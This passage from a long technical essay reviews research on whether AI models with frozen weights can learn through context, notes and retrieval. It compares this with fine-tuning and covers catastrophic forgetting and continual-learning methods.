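where $n$ counts the saved runs. The player in these histories keeps getting better, so a transformer can predict its moves accurately only if it also predicts the improvement. Laskin and colleagues call the method algorithm distillation.

They then froze the transformer and gave it new versions of the tasks. In one, a player on a 9-by-9 grid has 20 moves to find an invisible goal, and then starts again with the goal in the same place. In another, the player must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The transformer had trained on fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible arrangements. A third task was a maze that the player sees only as images, and its teacher was a deep Q network, the kind of program in Byrnes's thought experiment. The frozen transformer improved from one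 attempt to the next in all of them. A second transformer, trained only on expert play, mostly did not. When the researchers started both with a record of mediocre play, the second stayed at about that level, while the first improved until it was nearly perfect.

So a frozen transformer can get better by trial and error. But Byrnes asked whether the imitator would go on to do things its teacher had never done during training. These experiments can't show whether it would, because the teachers had already learned all they could, and they finished slightly ahead of the transformer. The new tasks also closely resembled the old ones. Anyone who knows that the goal doesn't move only has to find it, remember where it is and return, and the transformer may have learned this strategy without learning anything like the teacher's updates. It did learn faster than its teacher, which is consistent with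 this. Laskin and colleagues instead say it learned faster because each teacher was a team of players that shared what they learned, so any one player's record shows rapid progress.

The best evidence of more general learning comes from a gambling task in which the player chooses among ten arms. The arms that paid well nearly always had odd numbers in training and even numbers in the test, yet the transformer did almost as well in the test as the algorithm it had learned from. It cannot have simply memorized the good arms, but a player that had learned to try every arm could easily handle the change.

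Byrnes also has much longer learning in mind. The transformer needed a context of two to four attempts to learn well, or at most 200 moves in these tasks, while Byrnes's deep Q network trains for a million iterations. Laskin and colleagues name long episodes as the main obstacle.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Changing the weights can work much worse than context for learning facts. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on sets of 30 facts about invented celebrities, with each fact worded 30 ways. For some celebrities, the description always came before the name, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest model could then give the right name from the description 96.7% of the time. It never did so for celebrities whose name had always come first, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random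 one. Larger models and more data did not help.

Berglund and colleagues found signs of the same thing in GPT-4's knowledge of real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. Yet GPT-4 can easily infer that B is A when the sentence "A is B" is in its context.

This probably happens because training on "A is B" adjusts the weights to produce B from A, and the loss doesn't reward producing A from B. When the sentence is in the context, attention doesn't have this bias. A later question that mentions B can match the key stored for B, and the value stored with that key can carry information about A, because A came earlier. Suppose a firm fine-tuned its AI clerk on sentences that all begin with a supplier's name, such as "Harrow Ltd charges twice for delivery". The clerk might describe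 Harrow correctly but fail to say which supplier charges twice. If it read the same sentence in a note, it would probably get both right.

Other ways of training reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversals. So weights can store a fact in a form that works in both directions, but standard training often doesn't store it that way.

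Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods more systematically in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. The team included James McClelland, whose 1995 theory explains why brains learn at two speeds. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either by fine-tuning or by placing it in the context window, then asked questions that required some inference.

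In a test using 3,600 sentences about invented celebrities, the model answered the reversed questions almost perfectly from context. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, worse than guessing among the four names offered, because it always chose a name it had been trained to produce. Context had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on a set of 100 comparisons between nonsense creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The advantage was large for syllogisms, where the model had to conclude from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp.

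Lampinen and colleagues' most realistic test used a small encyclopedia. They took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with invented ones, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. Learning in context again did better overall than fine-tuning, even though the model was shown only about an eighth of the articles at a time, partly because it handled longer contexts poorly. But learning in context had almost no advantage on the hardest questions, where the articles stated only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else. Fine-tuning also did better on reversals here than with isolated facts, since related facts can support the same conclusion.

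The model was already old when they tested it, and they did not try models that reason at length before answering, so the exact gaps may not carry over to other models. Their remedy is probably the more lasting result. They had the model read the material in context and write out what followed from it, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did better in every case, and in many cases it did better than the model that had the material in context. This supports the consolidation step that Dorovatas and colleagues propose, because fine-tuning worked best when the model had already worked out what the facts implied.

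Context might also help to protect old knowledge during such training. In the abstract for a talk titled *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan, another of Lampinen's co-authors, describes testing whether a model that has inferred its task from context can make more targeted weight updates. The abstract gives no figures.

### How far from the training data can context reach?

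Examples in context often just show a model which of its existing abilities to use. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model scored zero at giving the opposites of words when it had no examples of the task. It scored 30.8% with one example, 83.2% with four, and 95.5% with 32. The model couldn't have learned hundreds of other word pairs from four examples, so it must already have learned them.

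However, in-context learning can go well beyond this. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a transformer trained only on artificial sequences. When given natural language in its context, it infers the structure from that context alone, with its weights fixed. Byrnes argues that evidence can't lead a learner to a hypothesis outside its range, and this model's range evidently included kinds of regularities that were absent from its training. Inferring the patterns of a language is still far from understanding a textbook written in it.

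Learning a new programming language is closer to the learning people do at work, because syntax, types and library functions depend on one another. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tested models on Gleam and MoonBit, two languages with almost no code available for training. Putting example programs or relevant pages of documentation in the prompt helped, but much less on the hard problems. Fine-tuning the same 32-billion-parameter models worked better. Continued pre-training, which can use raw code files and documentation, did better still relative to model size. On MoonBit, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the larger fine-tuned model on two sets of problems and beat it on the hard set, by 19.9% to 13.0%.

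Byrnes would expect this pattern, but it supports his view less than it seems to. A training set can hold far more material than the few examples or pages in a prompt, which may explain much of the difference. The models were also fairly small, and a stronger one might learn more from the same documentation. In Byrnes's favor, Gleam and MoonBit mostly rearrange ideas that any coding model has already learned, and a science with wholly new ideas should be harder to learn from a prompt.

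### A test with old books

A model trained only on old text could settle more of this, because modern science is new to it. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text written before 1931, is the obvious candidate. Some safety researchers expect that training it on modern science would work far better than putting ten million tokens of the same science in its context window. Their expectation is plausible and can be tested.

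The subject needs some care. Byrnes suggested linear algebra, but Talkie may well have read about matrices, which mathematicians were using long before 1931. Molecular biology after the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953 would be better. The same copy of Talkie would then meet the same textbook under four conditions:

1. The textbook is in the context, and the model answers at once.
2. The textbook is in the context, and the model can first write as many notes and explanations for itself as it likes.
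3. The developers train the model on the textbook, and it answers without the book.
4. They train it on the textbook together with inferences it wrote while reading, as Lampinen and colleagues did.

The questions should vary in how many new ideas they require, with each idea building on the last. To explain what losing a letter does to a gene, for instance, the model has to know that DNA codes for proteins, that it does so in groups of three letters, and that losing one letter shifts every group after it. If Byrnes is right, the first two conditions will work on shallow questions and fail on deep ones, while training will work on both. If the second condition did as well as the fourth at every depth, his textbook argument would be wrong, at least for models of that size.

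A control is essential, because a 13-billion-parameter model may be too weak to answer deep questions however it learns. Talkie's web-trained "modern twin" can serve as one. Another danger is that later text leaks into the training data. This must have happened with talkie, because *Introducing talkie* reports that the model's output reflects knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Models with earlier cutoffs would allow tests on more subjects. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents one with 7 billion parameters and compares it with others whose text stops in 1900, 1899 and 1875.

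The training conditions could also fail for reasons unrelated to Byrnes's argument. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a very small model on old astronomy books in which the Sun goes round the Earth. The model picked up the books' style but not their astronomy, and the share of its answers that put the Earth at the centre went from 3.3% to 1.9%. If Talkie likewise learned only to write like a biologist, a poor score after training would not show that learning in context works better.

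Nobody appears to have run the full comparison. The closest evidence is two separate results on programming, which did not exist in 1930. With Python functions in the context, every correct program the vintage models wrote was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. Someone else has since fine-tuned Talkie on 100,000 records of software agents at work. It then fixed about 20 of 446 real software faults, or 4.5%, according to the model card for *talkie-1930-coder*. The web-trained twin fixed 5.8% after fine-tuning for the same task, according to Featherless' *talkie-web-coder*.

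Both scores are low, but the gap between them is small. After further training, Talkie, whose original training text stops at 1930, could do most of what its twin could on these tasks, even though the twin had been trained on the modern web. When the vintage models had to learn from examples in the prompt, they remained far behind. But the two results come from different tests, and 100,000 training records contain far more material than a few functions in a prompt. The results show that further training can teach an old model much of an unfamiliar subject, but they don't show whether the same material would have done so in context.

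*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes using rewards to train a pre-1900 model to explain observations that the physics of its day could not, such as the photoelectric effect. This experiment tests whether the model can discover new physics, and its weights change throughout, so it provides little evidence about what a frozen model could learn from a book.

### Which of Byrnes's premises the evidence touches

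The experiments show that fixed weights can carry out some learning algorithms, which Byrnes never denied. He claims that they can't reproduce millions of steps of a large one. That claim remains untested, because the experiments covered only a few layers of regression and 200 moves in a dark room.

His premise that the truth lies outside what a transformer can consider in context now looks weaker. A network that works out the structure of language without having trained on any can learn more in context than his argument suggests, and so can a model that solves the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. He needs the narrower claim that learning in context fails when new concepts build on other new concepts. The work on programming languages and on Talkie suggests this, but neither kept the amount of material equal, so the experiment with old books would be worth running.

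Standard fine-tuning often teaches facts more shallowly than putting them in the context does. The evidence therefore counts most against an assumption that Byrnes's contrast between knowledge and information encourages, that what goes into the weights is understood more deeply than what stays in the context. Byrnes could fairly reply that his examples, AlphaZero and the human brain, learn through long practice rather than from a few hundred repetitions of a sentence. But he would then be conceding the objection that a frozen model's weakness comes from how it learned and not from the freezing.

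## How far context windows and external memory can stretch

An AI whose weights never change has to keep what it learns about a job in its context window or in notes. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and forecasts, estimated in 2025 that a window of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days of work at 30,000 tokens a day. He thought this might be enough for a newcomer to learn the job, if the work was mostly text. He argued that recall would not have to be perfect, because people who read a book a year ago remember what it taught them even though they have forgotten the wording.

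### The size of 500 days

The cost depends on how much the KV cache grows with each token. Llama 3 70B, the model behind Patel's figure of 320 kilobytes, has 80 layers. Each layer stores a key and a value for each of 8 heads, which are attention calculations that run in parallel. Every key or value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}.$$

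That is about 0.33 megabytes per token, so 15 million tokens take about 4.9 terabytes. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 AI chips, has about 14 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold the work histories of two such clerks.

Several techniques shrink the cache. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, name grouped-query attention and multi-head latent attention among those that made long contexts practical. Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3 70B already uses it, with 64 query heads sharing 8 sets. Multi-head latent attention stores one compressed list per layer and rebuilds the keys and values from that. DeepSeek's version stores 576 numbers per layer, compared with Llama's 2,048. Developers can also use one byte per number, or let most layers keep only the latest few thousand tokens. On the same 80 layers,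 the arithmetic comes out like this:

| Design | Per token | 15 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing between heads | 2.6 MB | 39 TB |
| Grouped-query attention, as in Llama 3 70B | 0.33 MB | 4.9 TB |
| The same, with one byte per number | 0.16 MB | 2.5 TB |
| Compressed list of 576 numbers per layer | 0.09 MB | 1.4 TB |
| Full history in only one layer out of four | 0.08 MB | 1.2 TB |

Developers can combine some of these, at some risk to accuracy, so memory requirements alone don't rule out Nesov's window. Sparse attention, in which each new token draws on only part of the cache, saves computation but not necessarily storage, because the rest of the cache must still be stored in case a later token draws on it.

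The running cost is a bigger obstacle. An agent rereads its context at every step. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic charged $0.20 per million tokens for rereading stored context with Claude Opus 5.5 around the start of October 2026. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 steps a day with a full million-token window would spend $200 a day on rereading. With 15 million tokens, it would spend $3,000 a day, far more than a clerk earns.

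Nesov's figure of 30,000 tokens a day is also modest. It is about 22,000 words, or an hour and a half of reading, and an agent can use that many in a single task. By Patel's estimate, 15 million tokens would hold only about 15 hours of video. Nesov's estimate works best if the window holds a selective record instead of a full one, which requires a person or a system to decide what to keep.

No leading product offers a window of this size. Qin and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have windows of up to a million tokens, half of what Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted two years earlier. Progress since then has been in how well models use their windows.

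### Finding a fact and following a chain

Leading models almost always find one fact planted in a long text. *SCOUT* (2026) argues that models still fail when they have to combine evidence from many places to answer a question, so this success makes long context look solved when it isn't.

In *ATLAS*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. They averaged each model's scores over lengths up to a limit, giving more weight to longer texts. When they raised the limit from 128,000 tokens to a million, the overall score fell by 24% on average, by 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and by 60.5% for the worst model. Some of the weaker results occurred because the test cuts the middle out of any text that doesn't fit a model's window.

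The decline also depended on the task. On a test with eight related items hidden in the text, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 85 to 50. On a test of learning from a long list of labelled examples, it still scored 98 at the higher limit. These results suggest that long contexts are better suited to teaching a model a laboratory's slides or a firm's complaint codes by example than to finding every relevant email.

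GraphWalks, one of the tests in ATLAS, shows how much difficulty chains of reasoning add. The model reads a long list of links between points in a network. Some questions ask which points link directly to a given point, while others ask which points are a certain number of links away, which requires finding the point's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. Agentpedia, a website about AI agents, reports Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5, a close relative of Fable 5. With a million tokens of links, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on direct links and 79.4 on chains. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 83.3 and 68.1. So newer models use a full window much better, but they still score lower on chains than on direct links at the same length.

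*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested longer chains, with yes-or-no questions about sets of logical rules. All the models did very well on short chains, but most declined sharply once a chain had more than ten steps. Several came close to the 50% they would get by guessing. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until 16 steps and then declined too. Longer chains came with longer texts, so length may have contributed, but the texts were well within the models' advertised windows. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found a similar collapse in accuracy on texts of about 128,000 tokens when it made the tasks harder in other ways.

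Qin and colleagues tried to separate these causes in 6,550 questions on real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. For each question they measured three things besides length:

- Scope is the share of the text that the answer depends on. The median was only 0.66%.
- Dispersion is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence.
- Depth is the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. To say which of two films came out first, a model has to look up two dates and then compare them, which gives a depth of two.

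Greater scope, dispersion and depth all lowered scores, but not by much. Going from a fairly low to a fairly high value reduced scores by 2.1 percentage points for scope, 1.1 for dispersion and 1.6 for depth, compared with 1.7 for length. Extra length lowered scores by about 1.1 points when the evidence was close together and 2.0 when it was scattered. The abstract's description of the second decline as sharp is hard to reconcile with a difference of less than one point. But the effects do add up. Questions low in both scope and dispersion scored 3.6 points above average, and those high in both scored 2.9 below.

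The clerk should find it easy to look up a supplier's delivery charge in a year of correspondence. Errors become likely when the clerk has to work out that an invoice is wrong because a contract changed in March, a refund in June replaced one clause, and a later email reversed the refund. Many such chains of reasoning are short, though, and current models handle two or three steps well.

### Ways round a finite window

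The simplest way to keep working beyond the limit of a context window is compaction, which replaces the conversation with a summary, as happened when Claude undid Patel's optimization. A less drastic version, called context folding, summarizes only the older part of the conversation and keeps the latest steps word for word.

Retrieval keeps the originals. The software cuts the documents into passages and computes an embedding $p$ for each. It then computes an embedding $q$ for the question and ranks the passages by

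$$\cos(q, p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|},$$

which is close to 1 when the two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. The best few passages go into the context window.

Retrieval works well when a single passage answers the question in similar words. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, found that it was much worse at finding every passage a question needs. In one part of their study, the system had to search 609 news articles, cut into 6,296 passages, for two to four separate facts, and it found at least one relevant passage far more reliably than it found them all. Probability explains part of this gap. If a search finds each fact 90% of the time, independently, it finds all four only 66% of the time.

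A search can miss evidence that doesn't resemble the question. In an example from Banerjee and colleagues, a model has to say which character cannot eat brandade, and the only clue is Stuart's statement that he is a vegan. A reader who knows that brandade contains fish can answer, but a search for text about brandade may not find that statement. Splitting documents can also separate a passage from its author, date or title, which makes it hard to answer questions about what a particular person wrote.

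Models with the whole text in context avoid these failures. But the comparison on news articles favours them, because Banerjee and colleagues put the relevant articles in the context, along with 20 others, while the search had to cover the full collection.

An agent that uses notes and skill files selects what to keep when it writes them, before a later task needs the information. A note might record that a supplier charges twice for delivery. A skill file holds a procedure, such as the steps for closing the monthly accounts, and can include a program for the model to run. The agent usually sees only a short description of each skill and opens the file when a task requires it, so a large collection takes up little of the context window. Methods such as GEPA and ACE use an agent's results to improve written instructions automatically. All of this depends on how well the model chooses what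 to write and when to look it up, and developers can train it to do both.

### Training a small model to manage its context

*MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to answer questions about whole books with no more than 20,000 tokens in context at a time. Most of the books were longer than 90,000 tokens, and the longest had 2.5 million. The model could search the text, open any range of lines, and save a note on what it had found, what had gone wrong and what to do next.

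Reinforcement learning alone did not teach it to take notes, because the untrained model rarely wrote a useful one that the reward could reinforce. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained it in stages:

1. GLM-5.3, a model about a hundred times larger, answered questions about books using the same tools.
2. Zhang and colleagues kept mostly the successful attempts and had GLM-5.3 go back and insert notes where they would have been useful.
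3. They fine-tuned the small model on about 6,000 of these edited attempts.
4. The small model then practised on new questions, and reinforcement learning strengthened whatever led to good results, including notes written several windows earlier.

The reward in the last stage was

$$R = \lambda_F F + F\big(Y + \lambda_M M + \lambda_C\,[1 - (Y - p)^2]\big),$$

where $F$ is 1 if the answer has the right format and shows no sign of cheating, $Y$ is 1 if it is correct, $M$ is 1 if the notes meet some simple rules, and $p$ is the model's stated confidence. The three $\lambda$s set how much each part counts. The last term rewards the model for being confident only when it is right. During the test, an answer with low confidence sent the model back to an earlier note to try again.

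| System | Correct answers | Cost of 4,708 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training, with notes | 36.9% | $37 |
| MEMENTO, with notes | 67.8% | $48 |
| GLM-5.3, with notes | 69.3% | $448 |
| GLM-5.3, whole book in context | 74.3% | $1,270 |

GPT-5.5 scored only 13.1% when it could save notes, but this is weak evidence about its memory because it gave its answer in the required format in only about a fifth of its attempts. Zhang and colleagues put its score at 57.1% after allowing for that. The fact that it never saved a note is stronger evidence, since the instructions described the tool.

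Not all of MEMENTO's improvement came from better notes either. When limited to a single window, where notes can't help much, the model scored 29.6% before training and 58.6% after. Carrying notes into further windows added 8.3 points, and retrying added one more. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from learning to search a book and answer questions about it. The 8.3 points are still a real benefit. A model trained with only the reinforcement learning stopped using compaction almost completely within 20 training steps.

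The results give some support to the view that a model can learn before release how to use notes, then keep its weights fixed. But MEMENTO keeps its notes for only one question. If the next question is about the same book, the model starts again without notes, whereas a clerk would by then know the book fairly well. Zhang and colleagues tested only English-language books and short answers, so nobody knows whether the skill carries over to office work.

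### A store that never grows

McDermott and colleagues, whose June 2026 paper argues for layers that train a small network as they read, want to avoid both the growing cache and the choice of what to write down. In their scheme the transformer still computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ for each token. A small network $m$, with its own adjustable numbers $\theta$, then learns to produce the value from the key:

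$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \beta_t\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t-1}, k_t, v_t),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error and $\beta_t$ is the step size. After the update, the software can discard the key and value, so the memory doesn't grow. When a later token has a query, the network's output for that query replaces the usual average over the cache.

They prefer this to dropping tokens that look unimportant, and use a short program to show why. It sets $x$ to 5, sets $y$ to $x + 5$, changes $x$ to 3, and sets $z$ to $y + x$. The correct value of $z$ is 13, but a model that had dropped the change to $x$ would get 15, even if it had kept everything else.

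McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that existing versions fall well short. The simplest kind of network is a single matrix, which takes little compute to update but can keep at most 128 unrelated associations apart when its keys have 128 numbers. Storing one such matrix for each of the 8 heads in each of Llama's 80 layers would take 21 megabytes, the same as the KV cache for 64 tokens. A deeper network holds more, but it may need several rounds of training for each new association. New associations can also overwrite old ones, so catastrophic forgetting can still occur within the context.

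It is also unclear what the small network should be trained to do. In most transformers, the key and value are simple functions of the same token, $k = W_k x$ and $v = W_v x$. If $W_k$ has an inverse, then $v = W_v W_k^{-1} k$ for every token in every text. A network that learned this rule perfectly would predict every value from its key without error but store nothing about the text it had read, so lower training error doesn't guarantee a better memory. Researchers have mostly tried these designs in models with at most eight billion parameters, and McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence yet from the largest models.

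One objection to relying on notes and retrieval alone is that an agent can't reread a lifetime of notes every time it acts. An agent with good search doesn't need to, so the objection isn't strong when the answer is in one or two notes. It is stronger for judgments like an editor's sense that an interview is dragging, which may come from hundreds of small experiences that no search would pick out.

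### What products remember in late 2026

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts, which it mostly added to when a user said something like "remember that". OpenAI now compares this to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. The June 2026 system picks up details without being asked and updates them, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later says that they went there in July 2026. OpenAI also cut the computation needed to serve free users to about a fifth of what it was, so it could begin offering them the feature.

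ChatGPT users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers about them. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*, OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may leave out some memories, and the memories can include things ChatGPT inferred but the user never said.

Always-on agents extend this to work that continues while the user is away. OpenAI introduced its version, called Dots, on 29 September 2026. According to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026), each Dot runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer and browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. A user can start a project in ChatGPT and continue it with the same agent in Slack or Microsoft Teams. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* adds that an idle Dot does background research in the user's connected apps, with read-only access. It also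 reports OpenAI's claim that Dots learn from feedback. Neither article mentions any change to the model's weights. If the weights stay fixed, a Dot that improves from feedback would be learning through stored context, as the notes camp proposes.

Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 can stay on task across millions of tokens and use its own notes to improve its work. Since its context window holds one million tokens, it must carry some information from one window to the next.

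### How memories fail

Few public tests measure memory from one session to the next. The memory test in ATLAS has questions about details from conversations of up to a million tokens, but the model has the whole conversation in its context. The test therefore measures reading, but not deciding what to save or finding it again later. Language models wrote the conversations, which could give similar models an advantage.

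OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT's whole memory system carries facts forward, follows preferences and stays up to date. Inbenta's *OpenAI ChatGPT Dreaming V3 Doubles Memory Recall, Rolls Out to All Users* gives OpenAI's figures for recalling facts, which rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8% in 2026. The system still misses about one fact in six on OpenAI's own test. The tests also don't cover remembering how to do a user's job, which is much harder than remembering which camera the user owns.

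A memory system can fail to save the right information. Before its training, Qwen3-8B tended to save the same note twice in a row, and only about 6% of its attempts had notes that met the simple rules. The early version of ChatGPT's memory missed whatever users mentioned only in passing. Even if the right note exists, the search may not find it, for the reasons Banerjee and colleagues describe.

Outdated notes can do more harm than missing ones, because the model has no obvious sign that they are wrong. In an example from OpenAI, a user back home in California asks for a takeaway that is still open, and ChatGPT, using a stale memory, recommends all-night restaurants in Singapore. An office has many facts that can go out of date in this way, such as who approves invoices or which discount applies, and often nobody announces when they change.

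Even a correct, current note may not override what a model learned in training. Banerjee and colleagues found that models became much worse at citing the right lines when a text contradicted their training. Notes are most valuable where the firm's way of doing something differs from common practice, which is also where a frozen model's training conflicts with them.

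## Updating a deployed model's weights without damaging it

Training a firm's way of working into the weights would end this conflict between a model's notes and its training. Nobody would have to remind the AI clerk in every session that Harrow Ltd charges twice for delivery. But the same weights also hold everything else the clerk can do, so the training could damage its other abilities.

### How two weights forget

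A model with only two weights can already forget. Suppose it multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2.$$

Earlier training has left both weights at 1, so the input (1,1) correctly gives 2. The model now has to learn that the input (1,0) should give 0, where it currently gives 1. Half the squared error on this new example is $\tfrac{1}{2}w_1^2$, and its gradient is $(w_1, 0)$. The second weight doesn't change because its input is zero, so it didn't contribute to the error. Gradient descent lowers $w_1$ until the weights reach (0,1). The model then gives the correct output for (1,0), but its output for (1,1) is 1 instead of 2.

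The weights $(0, 2)$ would have satisfied both examples. Every pair $(0, w_2)$ fits the new example equally well, and gradient descent stopped at the one nearest to where it started. So the model forgot the old example even though it had the capacity to fit both, and a language model with billions of weights can forget in the same way.

### Replay, penalties and added capacity

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. If the trainer puts the example (1,1) back, (0,2) becomes the only solution. McClelland and colleagues used replay when they taught their network about penguins. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, object that replay takes more computation as a model gains experience, because there are more old examples to replay. Language models also go through several rounds of training, and a trainer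 who wants to keep the results of every round has to replay material from each.

Another approach penalizes changes to important weights. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, dates from 2017 and adds a term to the loss:

$$L(w) = L_{\text{new}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{*})^2,$$

where $w_i^{*}$ is the old value of a weight, $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight model, the old answer depends equally on both weights, so both have $F_i = 1$. With $\lambda = 1$, training ends at (½, 1). The new answer is then ½ when it should be 0, and the old one is 1½ when it should be 2. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it cannot represent the fact that $w_1$ may safely fall as long as $w_2$ rises to make up for it. A stronger penalty would protect the old answer at the expense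 of the new one.

Researchers have also given the network extra weights for each new task and frozen the old ones. The usual form today is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It keeps a large weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product corrects it:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ with a rank of 8 contain about 66,000 between them. This add-on is called an adapter, and removing it restores the original model exactly. But while the adapter is switched on, it affects every input, so the model can still behave as if it had forgotten things. A system with many adapters also needs a way to select the right one. An adapter's small size also limits what it can learn.

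### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also lose its plasticity, which is its ability to learn new tasks. Unlike forgetting, this matters even to someone who only cares about the latest task. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of photograph apart. The networks classified 89% of new pictures correctly on an early task but only 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers.

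A new network starts with random weights, so its units respond in many different ways and training can build on the useful ones. Long training removes much of this variety. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a small fraction of the least-used units to random values, and their networks kept learning with it.

It is unclear how soon a language model would run into this problem. These networks were small and had no broad pre-training, and an AI worker that took on one new task a day would need five and a half years to reach its 2,000th. But the result means that a method can pass every test of forgetting and still fail after years of use. Most tests of the newer methods involve a few tasks in a row, or at most about a thousand facts, so they provide little evidence about plasticity.

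### Why a model's own outputs do less damage

Some kinds of training cause much less forgetting than others. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and learns from whether they were right. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method, then tested the models' older abilities. Models trained with reinforcement learning improved at the new task and kept nearly all their old abilities, while those trained with ordinary fine-tuning lost a good deal of theirs to reach the same level. In mathematics, even a small gain from fine-tuning came with a substantial loss.

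The two kinds of training have similar formulas:

$$L_{\text{fine-tuning}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ an answer, and $A$ is positive for answers that did better than the model's others and negative for those that did worse. What matters most is where $y$ comes from. Suppose a model that has to name an even number says 2 half the time, 4 three times in ten and 7 otherwise. Reinforcement learning discourages the 7s and leaves the model with 2 and 4, which it was saying already. If the training data always give 8 as the answer, fine-tuning forces the model to say something it hardly ever said before, although 2 and 4 were just as correct.

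Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits and clothing. They retrained it to say whether a digit was odd or even, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even one, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far a model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. Fine-tuning on answers chosen to minimize this divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the choice of answers matters more than the choice of algorithm.

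The size of the change to the weights did not reliably predict forgetting. The two-weight model shows why, since (0,1) is closer to the starting weights than (0,2) but forgets more. The KL divergence on the new task wouldn't help there either, because both pairs give the same answer to the new question. The rule is useful when a task has many acceptable answers, as most writing and programming tasks do, but it can't guarantee that an update is safe.

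### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and many jobs offer only examples of good work. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to use such examples while still training the model on its own outputs. The same model plays two roles:

1. As the student, it sees only the question and writes an answer.
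2. As the teacher, it also has an expert's example in its context, and it gives its own probabilities for every token in the student's answer.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The basic loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid c, x)\big),$$

where $c$ is the expert's example. This closely resembles the distillation step that could move an AI clerk's memories into its weights, except that here the student writes the text on which the two are compared. In practice the divergence worked better in the opposite direction, and the teacher's weights were a running average of the student's.

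The method works only if the model is a good teacher when given an example. On a tool-use test, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of the problems without help and all of them when given the relevant example. Its answers with the example also diverged less from its usual answers than a fine-tuned model's did (0.68 against 1.26).

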